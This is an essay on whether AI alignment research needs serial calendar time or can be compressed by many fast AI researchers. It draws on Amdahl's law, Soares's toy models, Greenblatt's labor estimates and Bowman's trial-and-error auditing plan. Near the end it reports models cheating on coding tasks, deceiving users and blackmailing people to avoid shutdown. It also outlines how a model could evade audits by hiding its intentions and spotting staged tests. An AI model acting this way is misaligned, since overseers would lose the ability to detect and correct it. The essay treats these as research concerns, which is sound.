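# Does Alignment Research Need Calendar Time, or Can AI Labor Replace It?

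## What serial time and parallel labor mean in research

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Most of the difficulty comes from overseeing these more capable systems. An engineer can read and judge a hundred lines of code written by a model, but nobody can do that for millions of lines of very complicated code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this example in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

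Some researchers expect alignment to take years of calendar time (time as the outside world measures it) because much of the work is serial, meaning that its steps cannot start until earlier ones finish, so adding workers does not shorten it. Others put more hope in parallel labor, the work that many researchers, human or AI, do at the same time. They expect a very large staff of fast AI researchers to do in months what would take humans years.

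Automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments with little human direction, already exist in an early form. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude work on one alignment problem, each in its own isolated computing environment, and share findings on a forum. They built the system because they had more promising directions than people to pursue them. They chose a problem with a single numerical score, but most alignment problems have no such score, as Anthropic acknowledges. A hard-to-check task is one whose result has no quick, reliable test of correctness.

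In that experiment, humans still chose the problem and inspected the results. Handoff happens when they let AI systems do nearly all safety research and make the strategic decisions about it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls this step "deferring" and includes building successor AIs and handling outside threats. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, separates handing off trust from handing off decisions. A programmer hands off trust by letting Claude write most of a codebase when they would not notice if it planted a security hole, and hands off decisions by accepting whatever file structure Claude suggests. At the scale of a company or country, handing off trust means that the AIs could seize control if they tried, and decisions can be handed off even while a human committee still formally approves everything.

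Lead time is the time a developer or country can spend on safety before a rival catches up. It is measured in calendar time, and making the safety team more productive does not slow the rival down.

How far AI labor can stretch a given lead time matters because existing proposals make very different assumptions about it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers lead times of two to nine months for a leading company acting alone and up to ten years under strong international cooperation. Redwood Research tentatively estimates that AIs that start out well suited to the job would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks after a handoff with only about a month of lead time, though it would much prefer more time for safety work. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable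 than any human, from 2030 to 2040. If nearly all alignment research can be divided among workers, much of that decade would be spent on work that AI researchers could have finished in its first months. If a large part of the research is unavoidable waiting, a company with a month of lead time will reach handoff before that waiting is over, however many AI researchers it runs.

### Researchers, speed and the pace of the world

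A research program can finish sooner if it has more researchers, if each researcher thinks and acts faster, or if the things researchers wait for happen sooner. People often group all three under "more research effort", which causes much of the confusion in the debate.

AI can directly increase the number of researchers. A new human alignment researcher needs years of education, whereas a new copy of an AI model starts with the same knowledge as existing copies and needs chips and money to run.

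AI can also raise serial speed, the rate at which one researcher works. Redwood Research thinks that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than humans. Speed helps more than extra researchers when each thought depends on earlier ones. If an argument takes thirty steps, each requiring a day's thought and building on the one before, a researcher at 30 times human speed would finish in a day. Thirty researchers at human speed would still need a month, because they couldn't start a step until the previous one was done.

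The pace of the outside world is a separate constraint. Training runs take time to finish, human readers need time to understand a result, and companies and regulators have their own procedures. On training runs, Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some of an experiment's computations must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening any one experiment requires a technical advance, such as faster chips.

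Researchers have some control over how long they wait for results. Wen and colleagues chose small models so that each round of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) took less than two hours. A chain of a hundred such rounds, each designed in light of the last, would still take up to 200 hours, or a little over eight days, however many agents worked on it. If each round took three weeks, as a run on a much larger model might, the same chain would take almost six years. Wen and colleagues remark that thousands of automated researchers in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Adding agents is enough to do that when the experiments are independent, but when each experiment depends on the last, the agents would also need to work fast and get results quickly.

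Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, makes a more careful comparison in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He treats an AI that matches human alignment researchers as "the equivalent of more human labor", and assumes that it would also run fast. He argues that if humans could eventually solve alignment by themselves, they could also solve it with that much extra labor. This seems right, but it leaves open how much sooner they would finish. That depends on how long the research has to wait for things to happen in the outside world. So the dispute is largely about how much of this waiting alignment research requires, and how far clever researchers could redesign the work to reduce it.

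### The critical path

Project managers find the tasks that hold up a project by listing all its tasks, noting which ones must finish before others can begin, and looking for the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest. This chain is called the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, explains that the critical path determines the earliest date the whole program can finish. Other tasks have some float, which is how far they can slip before the finish date moves.

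In an invented example, a company wants to know whether a new training method makes its model less likely to deceive users. The last column shows what happens if AI researchers cut every research task to a single day but cannot speed up the training run or the human review.

| Task | Cannot start before | With human staff | With AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the training data and code | – | 4 weeks | 1 day |
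| Train the model | data and code are ready | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Build a set of deception tests | – | 5 weeks | 1 day |
| Run the tests and analyze the results | model and tests are ready | 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Outside experts review, company decides | analysis is finished | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

The tasks add up to 18 weeks. If some people build the tests while others prepare the data and train the model, the project takes 13 weeks, because the critical path runs through data, training, analysis and review. Hiring more people to build the tests would not shorten the project, since that task could already finish two weeks late without delaying it.

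AI researchers cut 11 weeks of research labor to three days, but the whole project only shrinks from 91 days to 51, less than a twofold speedup. Training and review take 49 of those 51 days, so making the AI researchers ten times better again would save at most two days.

The example covers only one attempt, and research usually takes several. Suppose the tests show that the method failed. If the team had started with ten candidate methods, it could have trained ten models in the same three weeks, given enough chips. If the team can think of the second method only after seeing how the first one failed, each new attempt adds another three weeks of training. Much of the disagreement about alignment is over which of these cases it resembles.

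Trammell, who heads economics research at the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar example from manufacturing. Adding any number of today's engineers to a robot factory's team would not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He adds that a sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes in parallel. Better tools can therefore shorten the critical path, though building the simulator also takes time.

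### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering puts a number on how much extra workers can help. Let p be the share of the work that divides freely among workers, N the number of workers, and S the speedup, meaning how many times sooner the job finishes than it would with one worker. Then

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If one worker takes 1 unit of time to do the whole job, the part that can't be divided still takes 1 − p, and the part that N workers share takes p/N. The speedup is the old time divided by the new total, or 1/((1 − p) + p/N).

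If 90% of the work can be divided freely, 10 workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 workers about 9.2 times and 1,000 workers about 9.9 times. Adding workers can never make the job more than 10 times as fast, because the other 10% still takes as long as before. A job that would take one researcher ten years would take 1,000 researchers one year and about three days.

The speedup is very sensitive to the serial share. If 99% of the work can be done in parallel, 1,000 workers give a speedup of 91, and the ceiling rises to 100. Nobody can measure a whole research field precisely enough to tell whether that figure is 90% or 99%, so the formula is better for working out what a given belief implies than for forecasting.

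The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM, though Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. He was arguing against people who thought the future lay in linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for "housekeeping", the management of data, which seemed to be sequential. He thought special-purpose designs might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, so he put the limit at five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

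AI workers could be both numerous and individually faster than humans, so the plain formula underestimates how much they could speed up research. Suppose each of the 1,000 workers also runs 30 times faster than a human. If every part of the job speeds up by the same factor, the total speedup rises from 9.9 times to 297 times, and the ten-year job takes 12 days.

Now suppose that half of the serial tenth consists of waiting for the outside world, which no researcher's speed affects. Call that share of the original time w, and each worker's speed k:

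S = 1 / (w + (1 − p − w)/k + p/(kN))

With w at 5%, the speedup falls from 297 to about 19, and the job takes a little over six months instead of twelve days. Almost all of that time is the original half-year of waiting. The two cases differ only in whether one-twentieth of the original work was waiting or thinking.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) is a well-known rejoinder to Amdahl's law. It reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. On three engineering problems in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was serial, Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson and his colleagues got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by enlarging the problems. He argued that people with a bigger computer rarely run the same calculation in less time; they run a finer or longer one in about the same time. The parallel part of the work grows with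 the machine, while the serial part stays about the same size. By this measure, if serial work takes up a tenth of the running time on a 1,000-processor machine, the machine does about 900 times as much work as one processor would in the same period.

Both calculations are correct, but they apply to different parts of alignment. A safety team with six months of lead time can use extra AI researchers as Gustafson used extra processors, to look for many more kinds of failure in the same six months. This is useful, but it does not help if safety depends on one result that takes three years of sequential steps to reach.

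Gustafson and Amdahl were writing about computations, which processors can split without duplicating work. Researchers often repeat one another, and as Trammell notes, a second copy of the same paper adds nothing. Economists therefore usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their effective input. This duplication is a bigger worry for those who think alignment research divides well than for those who think it is mostly serial. Suppose 1,000 researchers overlap so much that they are worth only 100 who never do. If 90% of the work can be divided, the speedup falls from 9.9 times to 9.2 times, but if 99% can be divided, it falls from 91 times to 50 times.

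## The case that alignment needs long serial work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations working on AI risk, has argued that alignment depends on serial work. He was responding to a common defense of capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. Some capabilities researchers said their work did good on balance because it advanced alignment even more than capabilities. Soares thinks most such work does harm because it brings powerful AI closer, which uses up calendar time, while its contribution to alignment is mostly parallel labor, which he doesn't see as the field's bottleneck.

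### A project with a 25-year step

Soares explains the harm with a toy model in which aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks, which 180 people could finish in five years. Soares adds that 1,800 people working for ten years would be more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four 25-year chunks, and extra help cannot shorten any of them.

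The long chunks can run in parallel, so 40 people could complete the whole project in 25 years, with four on the long chunks and 36 on everything else. Hiring more people, even ten thousand, would not make it finish sooner.

If AGI is 26 years away, those 40 people finish with a year to spare. Now suppose that capabilities research brings AGI two years closer but also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work. Soares calls this trade "a death sentence" because, although nine-tenths of the labor is finished, the long chunks still need 25 years and only 24 are left.

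That result depends on the deadline he picked. In the same model, losing two years doesn't change the outcome if AGI is 40 years away, because there is still enough time, or if it is 20 years away, because the project would have failed anyway. In practice nobody knows the deadline or the length of the longest chunk, so each lost year lowers the probability of success. For someone who was sure that AGI was 26 years off, but thought the longest chunk was equally likely to take any length of time from 0 to 50 years, giving up two years would lower that probability by four percentage points. That loss might be worth accepting if the parallel work would otherwise go unfinished.

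Soares calls 25 years fast for the kind of work he has in mind, but the lead times in current proposals are far shorter. The most cooperative of Greenblatt's plans allows up to ten years, and Soares himself expects a handful at best once a rudimentary AGI exists. If he is right about the work, it won't fit into any of these plans unless researchers have already done much of it or AIs can think it through faster than people can.

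### Which work is serial

Soares sorts alignment research by how much it depends on having the right concepts. Observing how existing systems behave depends least on concepts, and many people can do it at once. His clearest example of parallel work is what he calls "AI psychologizing". If engineers could build comprehensible enough minds, and had good enough tools for looking inside them, many people could work together to figure out what such a mind was thinking. He doubts this will happen in practice, but he can imagine it taking up most of the human-years that ever go into alignment.

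Theoretical work is at the other end. Soares thinks that getting an AGI to reliably pursue a chosen goal will probably require a theory of minds and of optimization, the process by which a system steers toward an outcome. Researchers don't have that theory, and they can't divide up a question that nobody knows how to phrase yet. He places much current alignment work in between.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an October 2023 essay, Soares describes how researchers could show that they understood today's systems. They would hand-write small programs that do parts of what trained AIs do, which nobody previously knew how to program. They would find strange failures in advance instead of by trial and error. Several teams with these abilities would have competing accounts of how AI minds will work at larger scales. He thinks modern AI engineering, which trains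 enormous networks on huge amounts of data, works without any of this.

His argument depends on alignment being more serial than capabilities research, since otherwise a faster pace would speed up both equally. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" is friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI), MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that unfriendly AI "parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". He concluded that slower economic growth might be good news because it would leave more time for the serial part. According to *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response to the essay, his reasoning was that safety insights have to build on one another more than insights in AI generally do, and that unfriendly AI also gains more from raw computing power.

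In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, a defender of the argument named two problems that seemed to need deep insight: keeping an AI's goals stable while it improves itself, and giving it the right goals to begin with. Builders of unfriendly AI can skip both and try a wide range of cobbled-together designs. The defender gave odds between 2:1 and 4:1 in favor of this step and called it the argument's main weak point. The claim about capabilities has held up well, since companies have built very capable systems without a theory of how they work, but this doesn't settle whether alignment needs such a theory.

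Some of the serial work may have to wait for more capable systems. One of Soares's readers pointed out that people can't make much sense of the features a small image network learns from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of the features a deeper network learns from a large collection of photographs. If the serial part of alignment includes learning to interpret capable systems, it can't begin until those systems exist, so holding back capabilities would delay the start of the work as well as the deadline.

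### Waiting for a new generation

Soares bases his expectation of decades on the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone could have produced Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for a few years to rebuild the relevant concepts. He also thinks whole fields often advance by building on subtly bad concepts. The old framework gives the next generation enough technical skill to see what is wrong with it, and they are still young enough to find a completely different approach. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics, and he quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth is accepted only when its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

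Soares also uses this argument to answer an imagined opponent, who says that the approach of AGI will draw top minds and a great deal of money into alignment, so a few calendar years will contain very many researcher-years. He replies that if researchers have to rebuild the field's concepts three times before they can see the problem clearly, five years will hardly be enough, however many people join.

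His historical cases are few, and he chose them himself. One reader objected that mathematicians had greatly helped both Einstein and Grothendieck. Another suggested that historians should list important discoveries and check how much of the work behind each was serial, which would be a fairer test.

The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of Planck's remark in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, which studied what happened to small areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist died. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They built a subfield around each paper that one of these scientists had led in the five years before death, using an algorithm that matched other papers on the same topic by their wording and subject keywords. They then compared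 these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 others built in the same way around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

After a scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% for their year, and slightly fewer of the least-cited papers. The shift was gradual, and after five years the extra papers fully offset the decline. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and tended not to cite the dead scientist.

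These results support Planck to some extent, since a dominant figure seems to keep new ideas out of a field. They give less support to the idea that a field must wait for young people to grow up in it. Azoulay and colleagues describe the newcomers as outsiders who were "not necessarily novice scientists", and note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. Most of the leading scientists also didn't control funding or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on US National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three edited journals. The prospect of challenging them seems to have been enough to keep outsiders away.

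If that is how it works, a field could get much of the benefit within a few years by bringing in capable people who don't share its assumptions. It is less clear whether AI researchers trained on the field's existing papers would count as outsiders.

The study does not directly test Soares's claim, which is about replacing a field's basic framework. It covers what Azoulay and colleagues call normal science, in which researchers already share a framework, and the newcomers' papers did not radically disrupt their subfields. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, and theoretical alignment research looks more like mathematics than like biomedicine. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the need for a new generation of researchers than against the need for long serial work, which could still take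 decades with the same people.

### Whether leading researchers stack

Soares also argues that adding talented people saves little time. In his terms, researchers "stack" if quadrupling a highly skilled team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, people capable of leading alignment research don't stack, because each sets off in a new direction. He sees no synergy between the research programs of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another of the field's early leaders, and he thinks adding John Wentworth, a more recent leader, doesn't really speed up either of them. A few like-minded colleagues and good support staff might make one leader about twice as fast. Soares has tried and failed to get several leaders to work in the same direction, though he allows that someone else might succeed.

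Soares doesn't think the researchers are doing anything wrong. The range of possible approaches is very large, few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and any two who do are unlikely to share the same one. The leaders he describes avoid the duplication that Trammell warns about, but Soares sees little sign that their results combine.

He illustrates the problem with what he calls a "crappy toy model", in which every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Alignment then takes 30 years from the day the first leader starts, and adding more leaders doesn't shorten that time.

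Several readers objected that some approaches take less time than others, so a larger group of leaders is more likely to include someone pursuing a short one. How much this helps depends on how the times vary. One reader proposed a model in which each approach has the same chance of succeeding in any given year, however long someone has already worked on it. If one leader would need 30 years on average, the first success among n leaders comes after 30/n years on average, the same as if they had divided the work perfectly. Another reader replied that Soares's point still holds if every approach needs some minimum time. With a minimum of m years and an average of r further years, the first success comes after m + r/n years on average. The table gives the average wait in years under each assumption, using an arbitrary minimum of 15 years.

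| Leaders working separately | Every path takes 30 years | Same chance every year | 15 years at least, then the same chance every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 15.2 |

The middle assumption cannot hold for large numbers of leaders, because it implies that a hundred leaders would solve alignment in under four months. Some minimum time is surely needed, and the dispute is over whether it is closer to one year or to twenty. Soares concedes that paths differ in length and that new people save some time on average, though "not necessarily very much, and not linearly".

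More leaders also raise the chance that at least one is pursuing a workable direction, a benefit that a model of waiting times leaves out. Most directions may lead nowhere, and nobody can tell which until someone has tried them. If each direction had a 5% chance of being workable, five independent leaders would have a 23% chance of pursuing at least one workable direction, and twenty would have a 64% chance. Soares expresses a similar hope when he says that at least one of the current leaders may be onto something.

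Other readers thought Soares had overlooked slower forms of cooperation. Someone who enters the field now can read what earlier researchers tried and skip the obvious dead ends, even while disagreeing with all of those researchers. The lack of stacking may also be partly cultural. Academic journals force researchers to build on earlier work because they won't publish a reinvention of a known idea, whereas the online forums where much alignment theory appears reward people for developing their own ideas. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that control by a few eminent figures might help a young field, since shared assumptions and methods let its results accumulate. Soares's evidence is his impression of a handful of colleagues, which is too little to show whether the lack of stacking is due to the subject or the people.

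### Theory, craft and engineering

Another objection to Soares's history is that nearly all his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where work is unusually serial. Engineering is usually much easier to divide among workers, and one critic pointed to how quickly technology advances in wartime, when governments put huge numbers of people to work on it.

Soares's side replied that the choice of examples is no coincidence. Alignment, they argued, is not yet at the engineering stage, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once researchers have a framework for approaching the problem, an enormous number of engineers could work in parallel on implementing and improving it. Both sides agree that many people can do engineering work in parallel, but they disagree about whether alignment needs a long theoretical stage first.

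One critic argued that a "craft" of alignment, without a full theory, could be good enough for AI systems up to some level of ability, just as builders put up sound bridges long before they had a full theory of materials. Developers would use the systems they had already aligned to improve the craft for the next, more capable ones. The craft would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, which would probably mean agreeing not to build anything more powerful than people know how to align.

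Soares expects craft to fail when it matters most, which is when a system is able to take over. Developers can test the system only before then, and he thinks a real opportunity to take over would put it in a very different state of mind. He compares this to letting Bob play dictator of a small town before making him dictator of the country. Bob may behave well while his neighbors can still beat him up, but that reveals little about what he will do with an army. Even an excellent theory can break down in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics predicts motion very well at ordinary speeds but would send a spacecraft badly off course near the speed of light, and the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

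This is a good reason to distrust a craft that nobody has tested under realistic conditions, but a weaker reason to expect that theory must come first, since theories also have to come from somewhere. In the discussion of *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a critic brought up the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own data, and solved the problem of control quickly once they had a glider good enough to practice on. Another reader's example, nuclear fission, is less encouraging. Engineers did develop mostly safe reactors, but it took thousands of people many years, and they learned partly from meltdowns. Both examples support learning by building, though the reactor engineers needed a lot of calendar time and their failures were survivable.

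Some critics accept that Soares could be right but do not think it should change what researchers do. They argue that if alignment needs decades of conceptual work and AGI arrives much sooner, today's researchers will fail whatever they choose, so they might as well assume that quick experiments are enough. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a research topic, but it is less useful to a government, which may be able to change when AGI arrives.

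Soares no longer thinks that more time for research would be enough. He expects that anyone who understands a tangled AI system well enough to aim it will also see how to make it more capable, and he guesses that the first big capability gains will come before the first big alignment gains. If so, research done during a pause would bring dangerous AI closer. In the 2023 essay he therefore prefers a complete stop to a pause that gives alignment researchers more time, and he recommends other routes to an advanced future, such as uploading (running a human mind on a computer). His fallback is to make AI a science again, which he thinks works only if something prevents that science from leading to catastrophe before people know how to build AIs with good goals.

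## The case that AI labor can compress the work

Soares measures his 25-year chunks at human working speed. An AI researcher that thinks and acts 50 times faster would finish one in six months. Forty such AIs could complete his entire toy project in the same six months, which is within the range of lead times that Greenblatt considers for a leading company acting alone.

A task can be entirely serial and still take little calendar time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith explains that fast AI labor is appealing because learning to build superintelligence safely may require a huge amount of work in a very short time, and humans are slow and scarce.

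Any waiting still takes as long as before. If waiting makes up 5% of a 25-year chunk of work, the chunk takes about 21 months instead of six.

### How much faster

The figure of 50 comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who reaches it by multiplying several advantages. He expects AIs to run about five times faster than humans, and working around the clock gives them another factor of three. Better coordination and context sharing between AIs contribute a factor of two, as does switching between more and less capable models to suit the task. Multiplied together, these come to 60.

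Some kinds of work would speed up less. A researcher thinking through one hard conceptual problem has little to coordinate and few easy steps to pass to a weaker model. With only the first two factors, the AI works 15 times faster than a human, and a 25-year chunk takes 20 months. Other forecasters use similar figures. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, models a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times faster.

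All these numbers describe future systems. The gains companies can measure today are smaller and come from humans working with AI tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers' daily output of code had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

One critic of Greenblatt's forecasts argues that how fast an AI produces text is the wrong measure. Today's models pick up deep new skills mainly when a developer trains the next version, so a model could reason 200 times faster than a human and still be unable to master an unfamiliar way of thinking until its successor is trained. On this view, research that needs many rounds of such learning would advance at the pace of model releases. This resembles Soares's picture of a field waiting for its next generation, except that a generation of AI models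 lasts months. The reply was that AIs able to automate nearly all of AI research except the search for new methods could probably find a way past the limitation. This dispute is unsettled, and it matters more for conceptual research than for routine experiments.

### Eight years of work in two months

Greenblatt made his best-known estimate of alignment labor in an online exchange with a critic who doubted that safety research could keep up with capabilities. The estimate starts at handoff, when a company has AIs that outperform top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other fields that people can work on at a computer. He assumes the company spends 20% of its resources on the alignment and safety of future models and 80% on making them more capable.

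| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All AI labor at the company | assumed | 3 million labor-years per year |
| Labor spent on alignment | 20% of 3 million | 600,000 labor-years per year |
| Alignment labor in two months | 600,000 ÷ 6 | 100,000 labor-years |
| Working time for each AI | 2 months × 50 | 100 months, or about 8.3 years |
| Equivalent human staff | 100,000 ÷ 8.3 | about 12,000 people |

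Greenblatt rounds this to about eight years of work by 10,000 top experts. The same staff would do 25 years of work in six months. The 3 million labor-years already include the AIs' speed, so the company runs about 60,000 AIs at once, 12,000 of them on alignment.

He expects the total to grow because capabilities improve during those months. Once the improvement is equivalent to running the AIs five times faster, another two months would yield about 42 years of work from a staff of the same size. He says the error bars on these estimates are very wide.

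The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The AIs are almost perfectly aligned with what the company wants, and they try hard even on conceptual, open-ended and hard-to-check tasks.
- They stay aligned as they become more capable, or at least until they have done enough work to align their successors.
- Alignment research needs little computing power. Each labor-year comes with few chips for experiments, though the AIs can pursue purely theoretical questions for a very long time.
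- Capabilities don't advance so fast that the two months never come.

Greenblatt argues that anyone who accepts his assumption of aligned AIs and still expects disaster must reject one of his other assumptions or believe that alignment is extremely difficult. This seems fair. Soares does believe that alignment is very difficult, but in large part because the serial work would take so long, and 25 years of that work would fit into the six-month version of the estimate.

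### Three imaginary companies

Counting labor doesn't show how much progress the labor would produce. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) approaches that question by comparing three companies with very different staffs but the same total computing power, measured in H100s (a type of Nvidia chip).

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
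|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | all at the median of a leading AI company | what a leading company gets by hiring fast | all at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

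NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AIs take over its research. It has 200,000 AI copies, each as good as the best humans and 50 times faster, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with fewer, slower and less talented staff.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output within a tenth of the year it has. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so he thinks it should also multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by at least 10, and his best guess is about 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would hardly do better, has to explain why today's companies happen to be right at the point where extra labor stops helping.

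Greenblatt and Lifland concede several reasons why the two steps might differ. Because larger staffs duplicate more work, they cut the number of researchers fivefold for SlowCorp but raised it fiftyfold for AutomatedCorp. Those changes alter effective labor by about the same factor if it grows as the number of researchers to the power 0.7 in the first case and only 0.3 in the second. They also accept that a week gives humans little time to get anything done, which probably makes SlowCorp look worse than it should. Losing the few best researchers may also hurt a company more than raising everyone else to their level would help it.

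Greenblatt also concedes that losing labor may hurt progress more than adding it helps, if labor and computing power need to stay in balance. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but one with a hundred times the usual water gains little, because land becomes the limit. He doubts that this matters much in AI, since the field has kept advancing while its computing power grew by a factor of more than ten million in about 12 years. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than humans and whose AI companies resemble SlowCorp. They could run the same thought experiment and wrongly worry that faster researchers would add little.

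A reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the field's current methods would give SlowCorp's staff no good way to use their 625,000 chips per researcher. This mismatch would cause part of SlowCorp's failure, with no matching benefit for AutomatedCorp. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp whose whole field grew up with few researchers and abundant chips, but the reader had no intuition about how fast such a field would move. The objection removes much of the reason for choosing 20, though it doesn't show that 20 is too high.

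The thought experiment is also about AI research in general, where companies can measure progress with test scores. Applying it to alignment requires further assumptions. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt calls machine learning a "shallow" domain compared with mathematics. He says its advances come mostly from good intuitions about experiments and from accumulating many small improvements, whereas mathematics and physics rely more on deep ideas that are hard to find. Soares thinks the core of alignment is like mathematics in this respect. If he is right, a speedup estimated for machine learning is weak evidence of how much AI could speed up the part of alignment that worries him most.

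AI tools already seem to help some kinds of safety research more than others. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an essay by a safety researcher, suggests that the speedup depends mostly on how conceptual the work is and is larger for empirical work.

On the other hand, theoretical research needs little computing power. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, each working 50 times faster, but they get only about 20 times as much done, largely because they have no more computing power for experiments. Redwood Research expects labor to matter more, relative to computing power, for keeping AIs trustworthy after handoff than for capabilities research. Alignment research could therefore speed up by more than 20 times if AIs can do the conceptual work well, or by much less if they can't. A 20-fold speedup would fit a little over three years of research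 at NormalCorp's pace into two months, well short of the eight years in Greenblatt's labor count.

### Doing without a deep theory

Another argument is that alignment can skip most of the serial theory. In *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 Anthropic essay, Sam Bowman agrees with Soares that a definitive solution could easily take many years. But he doesn't expect companies to wait that long before using AIs of roughly human-expert ability, so he proposes relying on trial and error and investing heavily in catching the errors.

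Developers would train a model with existing methods and audit it several times along the way, including by inspecting its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behavior. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the likely cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. They would repeat this until the warning signs stopped, then release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. Bowman gives a small example from Claude 3.7, whose developers evaluated partly trained versions, found them cheating on coding tasks and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

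The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the process will produce a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and the second is that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Bowman thinks no single detection method would be reliable enough, but that half a dozen largely independent ones together would be. To get past all of them, a model would have to keep its harmful intentions out of its written reasoning and its internal representations, and distinguish real opportunities to act on them from many staged ones. It would have to do this without being much smarter than the people checking its work.

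The staged opportunities to misbehave partly answer Soares's worry that an AI will behave well only until it can take over, because they are meant to reveal bad behavior early. Finding none, however, is only weak evidence of safety. Repeated attempts also weaken the tests, because each attempt favors models that pass, whether or not they are aligned. Bowman thinks developers with excellent versions of all the proposed tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but those with only two or three tests could fail after a handful of attempts.

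The attempts are serial as well, since each builds on the results of the last. Bowman acknowledges that each attempt may require discarding much of an expensive training run, and that aligning even a human-level model could be enormously slow. His plan therefore replaces decades of theory with an unknown number of training runs, which saves a great deal of time if that number is small.

Bowman expects both hypotheses to start failing for systems that reason much better than humans. He hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy AIs at about human level that can do much of the remaining research. Handing research to such AIs is central to the case that Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He thinks humans need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do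 it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. If humans could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, he argues, such a model could too.

Leike's optimism comes from how quickly models improved in 2025. Early that year, several companies' models were cheating on tests or deceiving users, and he was worried enough to write an internal memo that, he says, "didn't age well". Anthropic measures alignment mainly by having one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. The fixes were simple. To stop models from taking harmful actions on their own initiative, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, Anthropic added some training examples and adjusted what training rewarded. Leike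 says this behavior then fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

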